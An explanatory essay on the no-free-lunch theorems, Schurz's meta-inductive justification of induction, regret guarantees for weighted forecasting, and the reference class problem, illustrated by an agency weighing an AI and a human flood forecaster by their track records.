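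With squared distance, even the weak version fails. The average loss for a forecast of p is (p² + (1 − p)²)/2, which is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, 0.34 for a forecast of 0.2, and 0.5 for a forecast of 0 or 1. A forecaster who says 50% every week therefore has the lowest average loss, despite learning nothing. Induction still has no advantage over its opposite, because forecasts of p and 1 − p have the same average loss, and "same again" and "opposite" still tie at 0.5.

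The weak version can also fail when loss is the simple distance between forecast and outcome, if there are more than two possible outcomes. If the river's level can be 0, 0.5 or 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a total loss of 1 over the three outcomes, and a forecast of 1 has a total loss of 1.5.

### Why the guarantee survives

Both the no-free-lunch theorem and the regret guarantee are proved, so they can't contradict each other. An example with three rounds and simple distance shows how they fit together. The pool contains two methods, one that always predicts 1 and one that always predicts 0. Four ways of forecasting then have these results over the eight sequences, where imitate-the-best follows the first method when the two are level, and exponential weighting uses the learning rate for three rounds, which is 1.36:

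| Way of forecasting | Average total loss | Average total regret | Largest total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Imitate-the-best | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Always predict 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Exponential weighting | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

In each of the first two columns, the figures are the same for every method, as the weak theorem implies. They differ in the last column, which is the one the guarantee covers. The theorem also shows how good the guarantee is. Every method has an average regret of 0.75, so none can keep its largest regret below 0.75, and exponential weighting comes close to that limit.

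Compared with always predicting 0.5, exponential weighting gains 0.73 on each of the two constant sequences, 000 and 111. It loses 0.14 on each of 001 and 110, and 0.30 on each of the other four. The gains and losses cancel exactly if all eight sequences count equally. Schurz and Wolpert disagree mainly about whether they should count equally.

### Does an even average mean anything?

Schurz objects that the theorem assumes an even *prior*, which gives every sequence the same probability before any evidence. This is equivalent to assuming that each outcome is the toss of a fair coin. Someone who believed it would learn nothing from the past, because after any number of floods the chance of another would still be 50%.

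The even prior also makes orderly worlds very improbable. About 4% of 20-bit sequences have the same value in at least three quarters of their places, but fewer than one in a million 100-bit sequences do. For infinite sequences, the even prior gives a total probability of zero to the worlds in which meta-induction does better than the methods it dominates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a similar criticism from computer scientists, who described the even distribution as the definition of a universe in which learning is impossible.

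Wolpert replies that the theorems use a uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms and don't assume that the world follows a uniform prior. Pointing out that the real prior isn't uniform is not enough, since a non-uniform prior could favour any algorithm. Wolpert also averages uniformly over all possible *priors*, and the algorithms again come out equal, so an algorithm that does better than another under some priors must do correspondingly worse under the rest.

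Schurz answers that averaging evenly over priors is an even prior at a second level. In his example, if the probability of a binary event is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the event's expected probability is ½.

The answer is right, but the example doesn't establish it. If p is the fixed bias of a coin and all biases are equally likely, the probability of a 1 is ½ on the first toss but ¾ on the third after two 1s. That prior favours induction. Wolpert needs an even average over every possible distribution on whole sequences. By symmetry, each of the eight sequences of three tosses then has an expected probability of ⅛, which is the original even prior. So averaging over priors adds no independent support.

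The coin example also shows that whether a prior is "even" depends on what one counts. Learning is impossible under a prior that is even over sequences, but easy under one that is even over frequencies. Wolpert accuses Schurz of favouring priors that are even over frequencies, and objects that statistical physics successfully uses the kind that is even over sequences. Schurz denies favouring either kind and says that priors here are degrees of belief, not physical frequencies. This part of the dispute doesn't affect the regret guarantee, which needs neither prior.

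Wolpert still has a point about uneven priors. Suppose someone gives 99% to the even prior and the other 1% to the two constant sequences. After ten identical bits, this person is 84% confident that the sequence is constant and 92% confident that the eleventh bit will be the same. A small departure from the even prior is therefore enough for learning. But someone else could give the 1% to sequences that stay constant for ten bits and then switch, and would be just as confident that the eleventh bit will differ. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these priors to the other.

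According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert requires the users of an algorithm to show that it suits the true prior, and many critics have accepted this burden by arguing that the world is in fact regular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this concedes too much, since Wolpert has given no reason to assume a uniform prior, or to suppose that the universe has an objective prior at all. They keep a weaker claim that needs no prior: for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other such algorithm does well. This claim, which resembles Putnam's result about sequences on which a given method always fails, rules out a universal learning algorithm but doesn't make all algorithms equal.

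### Whether correlated errors justify a preference

Wolpert accepts the regret guarantee and explains it by saying that no-free-lunch theorems compare algorithms in isolation, while the guarantee depends on how their errors are correlated. Two algorithms can have the same average loss even though one does much better in a few worlds and the other slightly better in many. In the three-round example, exponential weighting has a low loss on exactly those sequences where one of the constant methods does. Wolpert calls this a known kind of free lunch and says that, under the most conventional forms of Bayesian decision theory, it gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

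That is correct for someone who has an even prior and cares only about expected loss, and who would therefore be indifferent between all four ways of forecasting in the table. But the agency has no reason to adopt the even prior, and it may want to avoid doing much worse than a forecaster it could have followed, which is what the guarantee offers. Schurz accepts that Wolpert's comparison comes close to his own position, so the two largely agree about the mathematics and disagree about whether a small maximum regret is a reason to choose a method.

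### The contest between a method and its opposite

Wolpert also compares two ways of choosing a method. *Cross-validation* sets aside some of the examples, tests each method on them, and uses the one that does best. *Anti-cross-validation* runs the same test but uses the one that does worst. Both choose between a method that always predicts whichever output was more common in the examples and one that always predicts the less common output.

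1. The two methods always disagree, so cross-validation and anti-cross-validation make opposite predictions, and their expected losses add up to 1.
2. If the target is constant, anti-cross-validation is always wrong.
3. By the no-free-lunch theorem, there must be some other prior under which anti-cross-validation loses less than ½ on average.
4. Under that prior, cross-validation loses more than ½, so it does worse than a coin toss.

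Wolpert concludes that cross-validation can fail where another method succeeds, so it isn't true that it must succeed whenever any method does.

The agency already faced a case like this when forecasters A and B took turns having good and bad weeks. Imitate-the-best lost 1 in every week after the first, while a rule that copied the forecaster with the worse record would have lost nothing in those weeks.

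Schurz replies that Wolpert's contest is a *tournament*, in which the competing meta-methods can't see each other, while the optimality theorem covers only accessible methods. Suppose the agency adds a third method, copying the worse forecaster, to its pool of A and B, and the pattern continues for 100 weeks. Imitate-the-best, choosing only between A and B, loses 99.5, while copying the worse forecaster loses only 0.5. Exponential weighting over all three is certain to lose less than 8.

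This is a good defence of the theorem, and adding a method to the pool has little downside. But the enlarged weighting rule has its own opposite, which does well on other sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about computable predictors, noting that one can always add a troublesome rival to the mixture, but the new mixture will have a similar rival. So Schurz is right about accessible methods, but Wolpert's objection holds against any claim that drops this restriction.

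### The long run and the short run

Schurz explains that meta-induction's long-run dominance is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because a uniform prior gives the worlds in which meta-induction does better a total probability of zero. There are uncountably many such worlds, but they don't affect the average.

Schurz adds that we shouldn't give such worlds a prior probability of zero. That seems reasonable, since under the even prior each individual infinite sequence has probability zero, including the one that actually occurs. But this is a principle about which priors are sensible, and it doesn't follow from any theorem.

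Meta-induction can fall behind in the short run, and Schurz admits that it is harder to defend there. He argues that a forecaster should do well in orderly environments and avoid heavy losses in disorderly ones. Ordinary inductive methods achieve the first aim, and always predicting the average of the possible outcomes achieves the second. Meta-induction achieves both, though with a small regret.

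He supports this with simulations, run with Thorn, of every binary sequence of 20 rounds, more than a million in all. The pool contained an inductive rule that predicts the more common outcome so far, a rule that predicts the less common one, and a rule that always predicts 0.5. When predictions were scored by their simple distance from the outcome, every method averaged 10 out of 20, as the weak theorem requires. But exponential weighting rarely scored much below 10, and it scored well on the orderly sequences, though not as well as the inductive rule.

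With squared distance, exponential weighting had the second-highest average, behind always predicting 0.5. When Schurz and Thorn kept squared distance but gave equal weight to each possible *frequency* of 1s, exponential weighting had the highest average. With simple distance and equally weighted frequencies, the plain inductive rule was slightly ahead.

The simulations show what results an agency gets from meta-induction over a short period, but not that it should want those results. If every sequence is equally probable, always predicting 50% does at least as well on average as meta-induction when error is measured by simple distance, and better when it is measured by squared distance. Schurz's short-run argument therefore works only if the agency particularly dislikes heavy losses or has some confidence that the world is orderly.

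### Algorithms that take a model as input

A learning algorithm needs an *inductive bias*, a preference for some patterns over others that doesn't come from the data. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the outputs for 4, 8 and 11 are 4, 8 and 11. Most people would guess that the output for 0 is 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and each possible output for 0 occurs in one nineteenth of them. The guess of 0 comes from a bias towards simple rules.

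Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is less damaging than it looks, because many standard algorithms take both data and a *model* as input. A model is a set of hypotheses that the user considers worth trying. For example, the agency might consider only rules that predict a flood when rainfall exceeds some threshold. *Empirical risk minimization* then picks the threshold that would have given the fewest wrong predictions in the past.

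Standard learning theory justifies, relative to the model, choosing the threshold with the fewest past mistakes. If the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the model isn't too flexible and there are enough data, that threshold will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best threshold would. Choosing the threshold with the *most* past mistakes has no such guarantee. The same kind of reasoning justifies preferring cross-validation to anti-cross-validation. If no threshold predicts floods well, the guarantee still holds but is of little use.

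The pool in meta-induction has the same role as the model here. It contains the assumptions about what might work, and the algorithm is justified relative to it. But meta-induction's guarantee is stronger, because it doesn't require independent cases or a fixed distribution.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the choice of model also needs a justification, which may rest on other assumptions, and so on. But they see it as an advantage that these assumptions are local. The agency has to defend a claim about rainfall on its own river, which it can discuss with hydrologists, rather than a claim that nature as a whole is uniform.

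### Why large neural networks generalize

Modern AI systems seem to work with very weak assumptions. Large neural networks can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly, so they exclude almost no pattern of labels, and the standard guarantees for restricted models do not apply. Yet the same networks often predict new cases well when the labels are real.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, attributes this to a "soft" bias: the network can represent almost any function but prefers simple ones that fit the data. Wilson supports this with an older bound. For losses between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every hypothesis h:

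expected loss ≤ training loss + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

P(h) is a weight given to the hypothesis h before the data are seen, and the weights can favour hypotheses that compress into short computer files. Suppose a network fits 50,000 examples perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bits. Ignoring a small correction for the encoding, its error rate on new cases is at most about 8%, with 95% confidence. If the labels are 50,000 random bits, a network that fits them all will typically need about 50,000 bits, and the limit rises to 59%, which is above the 50% error rate of guessing.

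The bound is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it is useful only if a compressible network fits the data, which happens for only a small fraction of possible targets. It also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the networks' success to structured data combined with a built-in bias towards simple functions.

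Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that such explanations leave a gap. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single hypothesis to good generalization, although there are such theorems for the simplicity of a whole *class* of hypotheses. A hypothesis that is short in one language may be long in another. The three also note that compression bounds are informative only when the data suit the chosen description, and that assumption is what needs explaining. The assumption also seems to fail in some cases, since *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which the usual preference for simple functions is not the best one.

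Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no-free-lunch result also applies to attempts to justify the bias by its past success. However many learning problems someone has already solved, every possible next problem is consistent with them, and giving each possibility equal weight favours none. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore borrow Schurz's idea of accessibility. Their ideal predictor is a version of Solomonoff induction, which averages over all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. In their version, the programs can also consult all the information the forecaster already has.

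The result extends the Bayesian guarantee from the previous section. Under logarithmic loss, a mixture that gives a method the initial weight w has a total regret of at most ln(1/w) relative to that method, or ln m if m methods have equal weights. Ebtekar and colleagues show that another predictor can substantially outperform their ideal one only if its code contains information about the outcomes that the forecaster lacked. This makes the ideal predictor optimal but not reliable. No computer can run it, and the evidence that current AI systems approximate it is preliminary. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more sceptical about universal induction and argues that every learning method, including deep neural networks, relies on restrictive assumptions.

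### What follows for AI and human judgement

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to human judgement as far as it works like a fixed rule for learning from data, even though evolution and experience have shaped it. Ebtekar and colleagues examine the effect of selection with a toy model in which each creature is born with a fixed function from inputs to outputs and survives a day only if it gives the right output. If the first generation contains all functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth. Selection improves predictions on new inputs only if the initial population already favours functions that suit the world, so human judgement has an inductive bias too.

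If a flood and no flood are weighted equally, a forecast's average loss depends only on the probability forecast, not on how much the forecaster knows about the river. This week the AI forecast 20% and the human 70%. Measured by the distance between forecast and outcome, both have an average loss of 0.5. Measured by squared distance, the AI's average is 0.34 and the human's is 0.29, because 70% is closer to 50% than 20% is.

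The theorems therefore give neither forecaster an advantage. Someone who uses them to dismiss the AI's hundred good weeks would have to dismiss the human's experience too. Any preference has to come from evidence about these forecasters and this river, and from the assumption that such evidence is relevant to the coming week.

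## From the guarantee to trusting one particular method

The regret guarantee gives the agency a reason to weight its forecasters by their records, but not yet a reason to follow the AI alone. The agency may still want to do that, because one forecaster is simpler to use than two and it could stop paying the other. Schurz's argument for induction has the same gap. His theorem supports meta-induction, but Hume asked about object-induction, so the argument needs a second step from one to the other.

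### Schurz's second step

Schurz puts this step briefly. To the extent that object-inductive methods have been more successful than all accessible non-inductive ones, Schurz writes, we are "meta-inductively justified in continuing to favor" them. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, remarks that Schurz spends less than two pages of a 372-page book on it. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument in more detail. For the agency, it would run like this:

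1. Weighting the forecasters by their past success is optimal for the agency's pool.
2. If a way of forecasting is optimal for the pool, the agency is justified in using its forecasts.
3. So far, the AI has been the most successful forecaster in the pool.
4. Therefore, the weighting now gives the AI more weight than any other forecaster.
5. Therefore, the agency is justified in following the AI.

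Premise 1 is the theorem, premise 3 comes from the records, and 4 follows from 1 and 3. Sterkenburg accepts premise 2, provided the pool fairly represents what the agency could do. Most of the dispute is about the move from 4 to 5.

### How large the lead has to be

A forecaster can have the most weight and still have little influence on the combined forecast. Suppose the agency has 201 forecasters, and after 100 weeks the AI's total loss is 7.1 lower than each of the others'. With the learning rate that Schurz uses, the AI has about 100 times the weight of each rival, but the 200 rivals together have about twice the weight of the AI. If the AI forecasts 20% and all the others forecast 70%, the optimal method gives the agency a forecast of 53%, which is closer to the rivals' forecast than to the AI's.

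Sterkenburg therefore replaces premise 3 with the stronger premise that the leader has been so much more successful that the weighted forecast nearly coincides with the leader's. The agency then doesn't have to worry about which optimal weighting to use, because they would all give roughly the same forecast. Sterkenburg leaves open whether science has been that much more successful than its rivals.

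The agency can calculate how large the lead must be. If all the rivals are equally far behind, the leader has 95% of the weight when its lead reaches ln(19(m − 1))/η, for m methods and learning rate η:

| Weeks so far | Lead needed, 2 forecasters | Average per week | Lead needed, 1,000 forecasters | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.9 | 0.18 | 9.5 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 0.13 | 13.3 | 0.13 |
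| 1,000 | 39.6 | 0.04 | 41.9 | 0.04 |

The number of rivals makes little difference, because the learning rate is higher for a larger pool. The length of the record matters much more. In the earlier 50-week example, the AI leads by 10, which is enough to give it nearly all the weight. If the AI then forecasts 20% and the human forecasts 70%, the weighted forecast is 22%.

### Why the conclusion holds only for now

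If the AI loses its lead, the weighting will stop favouring it. An agency that had committed permanently to the AI would then no longer be following the method that has the guarantee. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument can justify following the favoured method's prediction only "for now", or perhaps for some further rounds if the lead is large.

The 50-week example shows how many further rounds that might be. The AI's lead of 10 would shrink fastest if it had a loss of 1 every week while the human had none. Even then, the AI would have 95% of the weight for the forecast in week 52, 93% in week 53 and 90% in week 54. So the agency knows in advance that the AI will keep nearly all the weight for about a month, whatever the river does. It doesn't know that the AI will forecast well, and in this scenario the AI's forecasts would be as wrong as possible.

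Schurz replies that "for now" can mean two things. It can mean that the justification depends on present evidence and that later evidence might overturn it. He sees no problem with this, since the same is true of any scientific theory. It can also mean that the justification covers only the next prediction, and he accepts that this is a real challenge.

### Whether agreement transfers justification

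Henderson argues that even the conclusion about the next prediction doesn't follow without the further premise that if one method is justified in a situation, and a second method gives approximately the same result there, the second is justified too. But suppose one person reasons carefully to a scientific prediction and another reaches the same prediction by flipping a coin. The agreement doesn't make coin-flipping a justified method, because justification is supposed to exclude being right by luck.

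A possible repair is to require a good reason to expect the two methods to agree. For example, a rough calculation may be justified because it simplifies a precise one that is justified. But Henderson points out that this works in only one direction, since agreement with the rough calculation does nothing to justify the precise one. Meta-induction succeeds by drawing on methods such as object-induction, while object-induction, when it succeeds, does so because of how the world is structured. So object-induction might help justify meta-induction, but not the other way around. Citing scientists' frequent success with approximations wouldn't help either, because projecting that success into the future would bring back Hume's circle.

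This seems right about methods, but the agency needs only a more modest claim. Unlike the person with the coin, it has calculated the weighted forecast and can see that the AI's 20% is close to it. If it acts on the AI's number, its loss this week, measured by simple distance, will differ from the weighted forecast's by only about 0.02. But its reason for acting is still the weighting, and the AI has gained no authority of its own. The agency should therefore keep collecting and scoring the human's forecasts, because otherwise it couldn't tell when the AI's forecast was no longer close to the weighted one.

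### From the next case to a generalization

Schurz has since tried to extend the argument beyond the next prediction. He begins with the principle that if a person has to act as if some method's probabilities were right, and meta-induction recommends certain probabilities as optimal among the accessible methods, then it is rational for that person to adopt the recommended ones as degrees of belief. This principle avoids Henderson's objection because it applies to the weighted forecast itself and doesn't transfer justification to any individual method in the pool.

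Schurz wants to show that today's favourite is the method to use *today* for forecasts about any future week. He doesn't claim that it will still be the favourite in every future week, which nobody could show. To test this, he extends the prediction game to distant events. Testing doesn't require waiting for them, because methods can also "predict" past events that their designers didn't use. Scientists can test forecasts of ice ages this way, although ice ages are about 100,000 years apart.

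The generalization Schurz wants to justify is *exchangeability*, an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Probabilities are exchangeable if they depend on how often an event has occurred but not on the order of the observations. If two of three observed weeks had floods, the forecast for week 4 would be the same as for week 400, whichever of the three weeks was dry. Schurz thinks we are justified in believing this about a series of events under three conditions:

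- The weighted forecasts are approximately exchangeable in every prediction game played so far.
- There have been enough games, on varied sequences, that nobody could have produced this result by tailoring the methods.
- The pool contains a simple rule that projects the observed frequency and, for each possible outcome, a method that always gives that outcome a high probability.

The constant methods in the last condition help detect change. If the chance of a flood rises from 10% to 90% after fifty weeks, a method that always predicts floods does badly on near-term forecasts and well on more distant ones. The weighted forecasts then differ between the near term and the more distant future, so they aren't exchangeable.

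Schurz's argument also requires methods to lose their weight if they depart from the true frequency. In his example, an event has a constant probability of 0.7, and one method in a pool of 100 forecasts 0.9 in 40% of the rounds and otherwise follows the observed frequency. He calculates that after 1,000 rounds the plain frequency rule has at least 11,638 times as much weight as that method. This figure is too high because he fails to cancel two terms in the expected loss. A forecast that is off by 0.2 adds 0.04 to the expected squared loss, not the 0.124 he uses. The corrected ratio is about 18, and reaching his ratio takes about 9,400 rounds, so his argument still holds but needs a much longer record.

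Even with a long record, the argument supports only generalizations about periods over which someone can test forecasts. Schurz calls these generalizations *weak*. His example is that all ravens are black, a claim he thinks most biologists would make about the next 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 years. A *strong* generalization, such as that salt always dissolves in water at normal temperatures, is supposed to hold forever. Believing it requires inferring a law of nature, and Schurz accepts that predictive success alone doesn't justify that inference.

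He also applies the method to success rates, which would give the agency an estimate of how reliable the AI is. This doesn't contradict Hume, because the estimate depends on evidence. But the estimate requires the AI's successes to behave like repeated draws with a stable probability, which they won't if the AI is improving or the river is changing.

### Which method earned the record

To credit a method with a track record, we first have to say which method it is. Bakshi calls this the identification problem. Object-induction predicts sunrises and the masses of electrons well, but it is of little use for stock prices or physics beyond the Standard Model. Defining object-induction as whatever works in the domains that suit it wouldn't distinguish it from the other methods in the pool, and would make its success true by definition.

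Schurz and Thorn suggest borrowing a criterion from the philosopher John Norton, who holds that facts about the subject, not universal rules, make an inductive inference good. Bakshi replies that Norton's criterion conflicts with meta-induction. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. On Norton's view, her inference was good from the start, because known facts about crystals supported it. But it had no record of success, so a meta-inductivist would have had no reason to favour it.

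Sterkenburg thinks Schurz can manage without a definition of the scientific method. People can tell science from horoscopes without agreeing on one, and the argument uses only the past success of science. That may be enough for choosing between science and horoscopes, but it doesn't help with choosing between two scientific models whose predictions conflict. The agency has an easier task because it knows which forecaster made each forecast, although it still has to decide whether an old AI model's record counts for its successor.

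### Rivals with the same record

Bakshi's other objection applies even to a clearly identified method. It comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. For any method, there are others that have agreed with it so far but will depart from it later, one in the next round, another in the round after, and so on. They all have the same record, so the weighting can't distinguish them. Bakshi concludes that the argument shows at most that *some* method in this family is justified now, which is weaker than Sterkenburg's conclusion.

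Suppose someone adds a third method to the agency's pool, which follows the AI through week 50 and the human from then on. After 50 weeks, this switching method has exactly the same record as the AI, and each has almost half the weight. The agency's forecast for week 51 is then 45% instead of 22%. If the agency moves its supplies whenever the forecast chance of a flood is above 40%, adding the switching method makes it move them.

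The agency might be able to outweigh the method that disagrees with the AI this week by adding methods that switch later, since those still agree with the AI now. But Schurz points out that this works only if each method switches once. With one such method for each of the next 100 weeks, only one disagrees with the AI now, and the combined forecast is close to 20% again. If methods can switch back and forth any number of times, as many disagree with the AI this week as agree with it, and the forecast returns to 45%.

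One of Schurz's replies is that his claim about the success of object-induction concerns methods people have actually used, and nobody uses methods like these. The agency could turn this into a rule that a method gets credit only for forecasts announced before the outcome. This would stop anyone from inventing a switching method in week 50 and crediting it with the AI's record, but someone could still announce one in week 1.

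Another reply is that the agency can achieve low regret relative to methods that switch between the AI and the human by tracking only those two, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. That protects the agency over many weeks, but it doesn't determine whether this week's forecast should be 22% or 45%.

Schurz also proposes keeping such methods out of the pool because they are more complex. Bakshi objects that this is an inductive assumption, since leaving a method out assumes that it won't predict perfectly. Giving the method a low starting weight would assume less. If the switching method starts with a thousandth of the total weight, the forecast stays at about 22%. Under the logarithmic loss, the agency's total regret towards the switching method is then at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so the agency has some protection if that method is right. But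 the starting weights now determine this week's forecast. Equal weights give the best single guarantee for the whole pool, as Sterkenburg notes, but this doesn't make them more likely to give a good forecast in week 51. Bakshi is therefore right that a record alone can't decide between methods that share it.

### What a single decision requires

An agency that only has to decide about this week can ignore many of these problems. It doesn't matter whether the AI will still be ahead next year, whether its forecasts generalize to the distant future, or which methods will start to disagree with it after this week. The agency can accept Henderson's objection as long as it keeps calculating the weighted forecast. But it has to check that the AI's lead is large enough for the AI's forecast to be close to the weighted one. It also has to choose the pool and the starting weights before it sees this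 week's forecasts. Otherwise, someone could get any decision they liked by adding a suitable rival.

### Infinite pools

The guarantee assumes a finite pool of alternative predictors. Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?*, proves that Schurz's approach fails if the meta-inductivist faces infinitely many.

To see why, imagine a pool with one method for every possible sequence of floods and dry weeks, where each method predicts its own sequence. Whatever happens, one method will be right every week, but the agency can't tell which. After any number of weeks, half the methods with perfect records predict a flood next week and the other half predict none. The same is true of the methods with one mistake, two mistakes and so on. If the agency treats methods with equal records equally, its forecast is always 50%. By the simple distance, it then loses 0.5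 every week, while the best method loses nothing.

No other forecasting rule can avoid this. Whether the agency's forecast leans towards a flood or a dry week, the opposite may happen. So for any rule there is a sequence of outcomes on which the agency loses at least 0.5 every week, and the pool contains a method that predicts that sequence perfectly.

The formula for the guarantee gives a similar result. Covering every possible sequence of n weeks takes m = 2ⁿ methods. Since ln m = n × ln 2, the limit on the average regret, √(ln m / 2n), is 0.59 however long the game lasts.

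The agency can handle an infinite pool if it can list the methods and gives them unequal positive starting weights that add up to no more than 1. *Solomonoff induction* shows that, under the logarithmic loss, the earlier limit of ln(1/w) on the total regret towards a method with starting weight w also holds for an infinite list. For example, if the method in place i has weight 1/(i(i + 1)), the agency's regret towards the thousandth method is at most 13.8, compared with a limit of 6.9 for a pool of 1,000 equally weighted methods.

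The limit keeps rising further down the list, so no single limit covers the whole pool. At any time, some method may have a perfect record but be so far down that its limit is still too large to be useful.

This doesn't allow the agency to include everything. The example has too many sequences to fit even in an infinite list. All computable methods would fit in one, but no computer could combine them, because Putnam's construction also rules out a computable method that is optimal relative to every other computable method.

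### Pools that grow

Real pools are finite, since people have proposed only a limited number of methods. Sterkenburg agrees that this protects Schurz from Arnold's objection, but thinks a related problem remains. People keep proposing new methods, and a guarantee relative to last year's forecasters doesn't cover one that appears this year. Sterkenburg judges that Schurz's argument "comes remarkably close to its grand aim" of justifying induction, but doesn't address this important challenge, which Sterkenburg argues requires a kind of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool.

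Schurz replies with a version of the theorem for growing pools, in which the average regret still shrinks to zero if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. The formula for fixed pools suggests why, since √(ln m / 2n) shrinks to zero only if ln m grows more slowly than n. If one forecaster joins every week, the upper limit on average regret is about 0.06 after 1,000 weeks and keeps falling. If the pool doubles every week, as in the example with all possible sequences, the limit never falls below about 0.59. Even a pool that doubles once a year grows exponentially, and its limit levels off at about 0.08.

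Schurz also writes the condition as m/eⁿ → 0. This formula is too permissive, because a pool that doubles every round satisfies it.

The agency must also decide how much weight to give a newcomer with no record. Under the logarithmic loss, it can reserve some starting weight for future methods and treat each one as if it had made the agency's own forecasts until it arrived. A newcomer with a reserved weight of 1% then begins with about 1% of the influence, and the agency's regret towards it from that week on is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. An excellent newcomer will have little influence at first but can gain it quickly by forecasting well.

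The theorem for growing pools seems to answer the mathematical part of Sterkenburg's challenge. But it doesn't help if the agency overlooked a good method it could have included from the beginning.

### When every method in the pool is poor

Suppose floods happen in 5% of weeks. The AI has an average squared loss of 0.06 and the human 0.10, so the AI's success rate is 94%, and over time it will get nearly all the weight. But a constant forecast of 5% would have an average loss of only 0.0475, so the agency would do better using that than relying on the AI, even though the AI is the best forecaster in the pool.

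The agency can prevent this by adding the constant forecast to its pool. The agency's average loss will then exceed the constant forecast's by at most a regret that shrinks over time. This helps, but the constant forecast's average loss will stay at 0.0475 only if floods remain as frequent as before. The only constant forecast whose squared loss the agency can know in advance is 50%, which loses 0.25 whatever happens.

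The agency may not always want to rely on a forecast. Schurz notes that an optimal method may be only slightly better than guessing, in which case it would be rational to use its probabilities but suspend judgement about whether its yes-or-no predictions are true. His principle about belief also applies only to people who have to act as if one of the available forecasts were right. An agency that can afford to keep its supplies on high ground all year doesn't have to act on any forecast. To decide whether that is worth the cost, it needs to estimate how often the best forecaster will be wrong, and it can't do this just from knowing that the forecaster is the best in the pool.

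## Which past cases count as evidence about the next one

To estimate how often the AI will be wrong, the agency has to decide which past weeks to count. Suppose heavy rain is due this week and there is snow on the hills. Over all hundred weeks, the AI's average loss was 0.15. In the twenty weeks with heavy rain it was 0.30, and in the twelve weeks with snow it was 0.08. Only one week had both. The same record therefore supports three different estimates of the expected loss, depending on which weeks the agency counts.

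A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone takes as evidence about the present one, and the *reference class problem* is the difficulty of choosing that set. The regret guarantee avoids this problem because it limits the agency's total regret over many weeks without assuming that those weeks resemble each other. But the agency still faces the problem when it wants to know what to expect this week, or when it relies on records from outside its own prediction game.

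### Why the narrowest class is not always the answer

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A narrow class leaves out cases that differ from the present one in ways that might matter, but it contains fewer cases. If a forecaster was right in 40 of 100 similar cases, the underlying rate is probably between 30% and 50%, but with 8 of 20 it could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

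The advice to use the narrower class doesn't help in choosing between weeks with rain and weeks with snow. Neither class contains the other, and the class of weeks with both is too small to use.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of all the main accounts of probability face the reference class problem. Philosophers often treat it as a difficulty only for the view, held by Reichenbach, that probabilities are long-run frequencies. But people who think of probabilities as degrees of belief, for example, still have to decide which frequency should guide their beliefs. Some versions of these accounts escape the problem, but Hájek thinks they do so only by giving no guidance about what to believe.

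Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The chance of a flood given heavy rain and the chance of a flood given snow can then differ without contradiction. This removes the puzzle about which is the "real" probability, but Hájek concedes that people still need to know which one to act on.

Someone who makes many forecasts is in a better position. Suppose an agency has one model that forecasts floods from rain and another that forecasts them from snow, and in 200 past weeks the rain model's forecast was much higher than the snow model's. The agency can treat those weeks as a class. If the rain model's forecasts averaged 60%, the snow model's averaged 30%, and floods happened in 55% of the weeks, then the snow model's forecasts were too low in such weeks, and the agency can correct them. So two models can't both match the observed frequencies in every class of this kind and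 still disagree widely and often. This doesn't help with a combination that has occurred only once.

### How a better overall record can hide worse results

The choice of class can also reverse a comparison between two predictors. Suppose an AI and a human have each answered 1,000 questions, some routine and some novel:

| Questions | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 765 of 900 (85%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
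| Novel | 40 of 100 (40%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |
| All | 805 of 1,000 (80.5%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) |

The AI leads by 18.5 percentage points overall, but the human is better at both routine and novel questions. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, and it happens here because 90% of the AI's questions were routine, while 80% of the human's were novel. If each had kept their own success rates on routine and novel questions, the human would have scored 86.5% on the AI's mix of questions, and the AI would have scored 49% on the human's.

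Track records can easily mislead without anyone intending it. If an office lets an AI handle ordinary cases and passes the hard ones to an expert, then the better the office is at spotting hard cases, the worse the expert's record will look.

Scoring both on the same questions prevents this reversal. Each class then makes up the same share of both records, so:

AI's overall lead = sum over classes of (the class's share of the questions) × (AI's success rate in the class − human's success rate in the class)

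If the AI is behind in every class, every term is negative, so it must be behind overall. This holds in the agency's prediction game because both forecasters make a forecast every week.

An AI that answers more questions correctly than a human overall can still be worse at some kinds of question. Suppose both answer the same 900 routine and 100 novel questions. The AI gets 95% of the routine ones and 40% of the novel ones right, and the human gets 90% and 55%, so the AI leads by 895 to 865. With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, exponential weighting gives the AI about 90% of the weight for the next question, even if that question is novel. If it used only the 100 novel questions, it would give the human about 97%.

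### What it costs to split a record

The agency could keep separate weights for each class of question. It would then do almost as well as someone who knew the best method for each class, which is a higher standard than the best single method overall. However, each set of weights would be based on fewer rounds.

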